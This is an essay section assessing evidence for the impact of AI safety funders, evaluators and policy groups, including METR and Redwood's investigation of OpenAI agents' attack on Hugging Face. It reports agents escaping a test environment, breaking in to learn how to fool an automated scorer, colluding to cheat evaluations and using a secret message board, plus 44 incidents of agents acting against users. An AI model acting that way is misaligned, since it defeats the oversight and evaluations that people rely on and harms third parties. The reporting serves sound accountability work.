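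## Evidence on research, evaluation and policy organisations

It is usually easy to see what a research, testing or policy group has produced, but much harder to find out what would have happened without it. These groups succeed only when somebody else acts differently, such as a developer who fixes a monitoring system or a legislator who rewrites a clause. Those people seldom explain why, whereas a training programme can at least look up where its graduates work.

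### Research and data groups

Research groups are usually judged by whether outsiders use their work. Coefficient Giving funded Cybench, a hacking benchmark of 40 tasks from past competitions, which easily meets that standard. The American and British governments' AI institutes used it to test OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. The model solved 45 per cent of the tasks, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models they tested.

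Few AI safety grants can be traced as far as an official test. But o1 was still released, and no developer seems to have said publicly that a Cybench score led it to delay a release or add a safeguard. Without Cybench, the institutes would probably have relied more on their own tests, which outsiders can't run. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, so a donor who funds one may get only a few years of use from it. By July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which includes tasks so hard that its builders thought some might be impossible.

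Epoch AI's funding is easier to trace, because its *Funders* page lists nearly every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount. Coefficient Giving gave $1.96 million in June 2022 and had given about $13.2 million by January 2025. The first full International AI Safety Report, commissioned by a group of governments, came out that month and cited Epoch's work. Coefficient says the British government has also cited Epoch's work.

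Coefficient's total has since reached $47.8 million, about 96 per cent of the donations whose amounts Epoch discloses. Epoch also earns money from AI companies, governments and investors, so it might have survived in a smaller form without Coefficient. But with so few other donors, Coefficient can fairly claim that much of Epoch's public data wouldn't exist without its donations.

Coefficient also cites praise from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He chaired the International AI Safety Report, so his praise and the report's citation are closer to one endorsement than two. Epoch's clients, who include the EU's AI Office and Britain's science department, are better evidence. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, and officials who pay that much presumably find the work useful. Outsiders can't tell which decisions the work changed, partly because Epoch doesn't recommend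 policies. It might tell officials how many developers a rule would cover, then leave them to decide whether that is too many.

Most research charities offer vaguer evidence. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* claims that the group's work has influenced safety practices at major AI companies, but names neither a company nor a practice. FAR.AI also aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028 but does not define the term, so it will be hard to judge whether it has succeeded. Outsiders can check the research itself, including the finding that AI systems can be better than any human at a task and still have serious weaknesses.

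Redwood has a stronger claim, because the UK AI Security Institute now works on AI control, the approach Redwood pioneered. The institute has its own staff and budget and could have chosen another topic, so its choice shows that other experts think the approach is promising, though not yet that it has made any AI system safer.

### METR and Redwood after the Hugging Face attack

Model testers succeed when their findings change what a developer or a government does. The clearest case so far is the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 26 August 2026, METR and Redwood published a 91-page report on it, and OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day.

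OpenAI didn't pay the two groups, whose policy is to refuse such payments. But SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that they used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI to run its models. Coefficient's $36.6 million grant to Redwood supports the whole organisation, and the visit to OpenAI took three people six days, so TNW overstates the grant's role when it calls it the grant that bought the investigation. It would be fairer to say that the grant helped maintain a group that could send an expert at short notice. METR has a wider set of donors, including the Pew and Packard foundations and the Audacious Project, a funding programme housed at TED.

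OpenAI asked for the review and set its limits. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it asked the investigators to look only at the week of 7 to 13 July. They spoke to staff and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI withheld the unreleased model that did most to start the attack and hadn't kept about 10 per cent of the logs. The review didn't cover the agents' earlier escape from the test environment or OpenAI's response after discovering the attack. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI models to analyse it. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said the results were often wrong or missed key details.

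Even so, METR and Redwood corrected the public account of the attack. In July OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce answers, and had broken in mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer. This matters for preventing another attack, because securing the answers wouldn't have removed the main reason for the break-in. The investigators don't deserve credit for revealing the agents' secret message board, because OpenAI had disclosed it three weeks earlier.

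The effects of METR and Redwood's report are harder to identify. In its own report, OpenAI announced closer monitoring and better isolation of its test systems, so the publication of METR and Redwood's report can't have caused those changes. The investigators may still have influenced the changes while at OpenAI.

Outside evaluators have since gained much better access to AI companies. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let them work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research,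 Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors.

The table compares three arrangements. In the first, METR (2025) signed a non-disclosure agreement and reviewed how OpenAI had tested a model for dangerous abilities. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
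| METR's review for OpenAI, 2025 | A narrow scope that OpenAI defined | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff have, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings; it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, November 2026 | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, for four months | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees tell it |

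METR's bargaining probably helped. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic then became more flexible. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published the terms it wanted. SecureBio, which reviews Anthropic's work on biological risks, still needs the company's approval to publish, though that could be because the subject is so sensitive.

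But METR was only one of the causes. The attack had frightened people, and in September the companies signed a White House accord committing them to outside assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI as acting under political pressure. If METR and Redwood hadn't written their report, the companies might well have promised something similar, though they would have had fewer credible people to invite.

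Critics think OpenAI has already fallen short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Her comments appeared in an NPR story that Head Topics reposted as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. Mowshowitz seems right both to welcome the choice of assessors and to agree that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge.

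Donors can make evaluators financially independent of the companies they evaluate. Anthropic directly pays Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already runs a joint business group, to evaluate it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. A non-profit funded by other donors can publish unfavourable findings without losing a client. However, Ruth may not be able to fund METR. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, which would presumably include grants they recommend from a donor-advised fund.

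There is also evidence that good testing may not be enough to prevent attacks. In May 2026 METR published a review of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from closed test environments. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face despite METR's warning about this kind of danger.

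The 2025 review raises a similar doubt, because a donor would need to know which of METR's 17 recommendations OpenAI followed and whether it would have done so anyway. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network compared the limits on the Hugging Face investigation to an aircraft manufacturer restricting a crash inquiry. Kahn, who reports the comparison, wants a regulator that can force companies to hand over evidence. If he is right, testers will achieve much more once policy groups have secured a law creating such a regulator.

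### Who deserves credit for California's SB 53?

Laws are easier to find than changes inside a company, but more people claim credit for them. California's SB 53, one of the first American laws aimed at the most advanced AI systems, shows how hard it is to divide that credit.

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. He then asked a group of academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, for advice. In early 2025 Wiener introduced a less strict bill, SB 53, which at first would only have protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In June the academics recommended more openness from AI developers. In July Wiener amended the bill to require developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, from 2030, undergo outside audits.

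Business associations lobbied against the bill. OpenAI urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead of adding separate Californian ones. Wiener removed the audits in September, Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

The non-profits Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill from the start and often helps to draft it and find witnesses. All three could reasonably tell donors that they helped pass a law.

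Evaluators often examine such claims using *contribution analysis*, which John Mayne, a Canadian evaluator, developed for cases where nobody can run an experiment. An evaluator lists each step by which a group is supposed to have influenced the result, gathers evidence for each step, and then looks for other explanations. The evaluator then judges whether the group was a necessary part of a combination of causes that produced the result, even if its work would not have been enough alone.

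The sponsors of SB 53 demonstrably took part, but its success has several other possible explanations. Wiener had already fought for one AI safety bill and didn't need much persuading to write another. The academics had recommended the new transparency requirements. Several companies already published safety plans voluntarily, so a law requiring them added little burden, and Anthropic's support made it harder to argue that the bill was unworkable for the industry. The bill's supporters also couldn't protect everything they wanted, since the audit requirement was dropped. To credit Encode with a particular clause, a donor would need a draft or email showing that Encode proposed it first, or a legislative aide who remembers that it did.

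Some evidence of Encode's importance comes from an opponent, OpenAI. While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, for communications about the bill, among other things. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Elon Musk, who was suing it, was behind Encode. A company seldom spends lawyers' time on a group it thinks harmless, but OpenAI's dispute with Musk could explain the subpoena even if the bill played no part.

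Contribution analysis works badly when several groups claim credit for the same win. Suppose three groups help pass a law that does $30 million worth of good. If all three were necessary, each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without its work, and can report $30 million of good. A donor who adds up the three claims gets $90 million, three times the true figure.

Now suppose any two of the groups would have been enough. No single group was necessary, so each gets no credit under the same test, although the law would have failed if two had not taken part. Dividing the credit equally gives each group $10 million in both cases. The Shapley value, a general method economists use for such divisions, averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could have joined.

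Even with credit fairly divided, Ruth can't decide what to fund next without knowing how much her gift would raise the chance of another law. If a $1 million campaign raises a bill's chance of passing from 60 to 75 per cent, an additional law costs $6.7 million. If it raises the chance only to 62 per cent, an additional law costs $50 million. Nobody could tell these cases apart by watching one bill pass. She can at least ask a sponsor what it did when the bill was at risk of failing, and check the answer with someone in the legislature.

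The benefit of SB 53 is also uncertain. It may have had some influence beyond California, because New York's governor signed her state's RAISE Act only after changes that brought it closer to SB 53. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, both illegal long before SB 53.

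Think tanks usually have less concrete evidence of their impact than the sponsors of a law. Coefficient lists among its successes its support for RAND and the Center for New American Security, which study how to secure AI chips and models, but doesn't name a policy that resulted. Protest groups may change public opinion, but so do news stories about runaway AI agents, and separating the two effects would take a careful survey.

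### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Funders' worst mistakes may matter more than their successes. The example critics mention most often is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The three-year grant was mainly intended to gain a partnership through which Open Philanthropy could influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, despite family ties to OpenAI staff that Open Philanthropy disclosed.

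Critics say Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped build the company that started the current AI race. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and released ChatGPT in 2022, and its rivals hurried to catch up. Open Philanthropy's support may also have reassured safety-minded researchers who were deciding whether to work at OpenAI.

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges, but by OpenAI's own later account the non-profit raised only about $135 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was more than a fifth of that. Musk, another large donor, left the board in 2018, so the grant helped cover some years when money was short. This weakens the argument by the grant's defenders that OpenAI had rich backers and would have grown anyway. However, Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, and OpenAI might have found such an investor a little earlier if it had been more desperate.

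The better defence is that the board seat gave people worried about AI some power. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the formal power to remove a chief executive they didn't trust, but they couldn't keep him out.

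On balance the grant looks like a mistake, because Open Philanthropy was paying for lasting influence over how OpenAI handled safety and there is little sign that it got any. OpenAI would probably have become very large without the money, which weakens the usual criticism that the grant helped it grow. Someone who thinks Karnofsky prevented bad decisions in private could reasonably disagree, and outsiders have no way to check whether he did.

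### When safety work speeds up AI

Successful research can also do harm. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. The method makes a model more likely to do what users ask, but it also helped turn text generators into ChatGPT, a hugely successful product.

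FAR.AI cites the method as an example of how transformative safety research can be, while critics say it sped up the race. Paul Christiano, one of its main developers, has argued that others would soon have done similar work and that researchers needed it before they could study harder problems. He is probably right that someone else would have developed it, but even a delay of several months might have been useful.

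Delaying dangerous AI by one day could be worth roughly $5 million of safety work, because AI safety's main funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, or $5 million a day. If a $1 million project instead brings dangerous AI forward by a day, it has to do at least $5 million worth of good to make up for the day of work everyone else loses. Most projects probably change the date by much less than a day, but a method that every AI company adopts could easily change it by a whole day.

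Epoch AI is unusually open about this risk, acknowledging that many of its projects may help advance AI and that its staff disagree about whether such progress is good for the world. It built FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Benchmarks like this give developers a target as well as a way to measure progress. Epoch didn't reveal OpenAI's role until December 2024 and later admitted that it should have been more open. In 2025 three people from Epoch, including one of its co-founders, started Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Donors who had funded their work at Epoch to help society understand AI had also unintentionally helped them prepare to start this company.

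These effects don't make Epoch a bad charity, because governments need its data and AI companies could measure their own progress without it. But a donor who thinks the speed of AI development is the main danger should count them against it.

### Groups that closed or admitted failure

Some organisations have published their own failures. In 2020 MIRI told supporters that the research programme it had begun three years earlier had gone much worse than it had hoped, and that it was looking for a new strategy. The programme took up years of work by talented people, but the announcement let donors reconsider their support, which few research groups make so easy.

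Lightcone closed its shared offices in Berkeley in 2023, although they were a success by the usual measures, such as the number of AI safety researchers who used them. Its leaders said they were no longer sure the people they were helping were making the world safer, partly because so much of the field had ties to the companies building advanced AI.

The Center for AI Policy, which drafted bills and lobbied Congress for strict AI rules, ran out of money in 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute, which did much to start academic research on dangers from AI, closed in 2024 after years of conflict with the University of Oxford faculty that housed it. Neither closure shows that the work was bad, because a group can close when funders dislike its strategy or a university won't let it hire. A weak group can also carry on for years if it has one loyal donor.

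### How strong is the evidence?

Funders choose most of the success stories that donors hear. Coefficient's October 2025 article describes "wins" from ten years of grants. It covers Cybench, Epoch and Redwood, but not the OpenAI grant, which was by far Coefficient's largest early grant in AI. Coefficient admits in the article that it was slow to fund technical safety research, but that is easier to admit than having funded something harmful. The article was an appeal for more donors, so readers shouldn't expect a balanced record.

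Independent evaluations are rare. Arb Research evaluated AI Safety Camp, and Nuño Sempere followed up some of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants. Nobody seems to have published one on the overall effect of METR, Redwood, Epoch or any of SB 53's sponsors. The nearest substitutes are the reviews by Dickens and Mowshowitz, which assess many groups quickly, and journalists' reporting on particular events.

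An evaluator could gather much better evidence without running an experiment. For $50,000, say, a donor could pay someone to pick 20 of a funder's grants at random, interview the people who were supposed to use the results, and publish the findings whatever they were. Random selection would matter more than the number of interviews, because it would stop the funder from choosing the examples.

The ratings in the table are a judgement about the published evidence, not about how much good each kind of organisation does.

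| Kind of organisation | Best evidence | Main gap | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training programmes | Where graduates work | What similar people did without the programme | Moderate |
| Benchmarks and data | Official use of Cybench and Epoch's data | A decision that would have been different | Moderate for use, weak for effect |
| Technical research | Papers that others can check; government work on AI control | Whether AI systems in use are safer | Moderate for quality, weak for effect |
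| Model testers | A corrected account of the Hugging Face attack; better access since | Harm that testing prevented | Moderate for findings, weak for prevention |
| Policy research | Citations and consultations | Which rules officials changed because of it | Weak |
| Advocacy | Sponsorship of SB 53 | Whether the law would have passed anyway | Weak |
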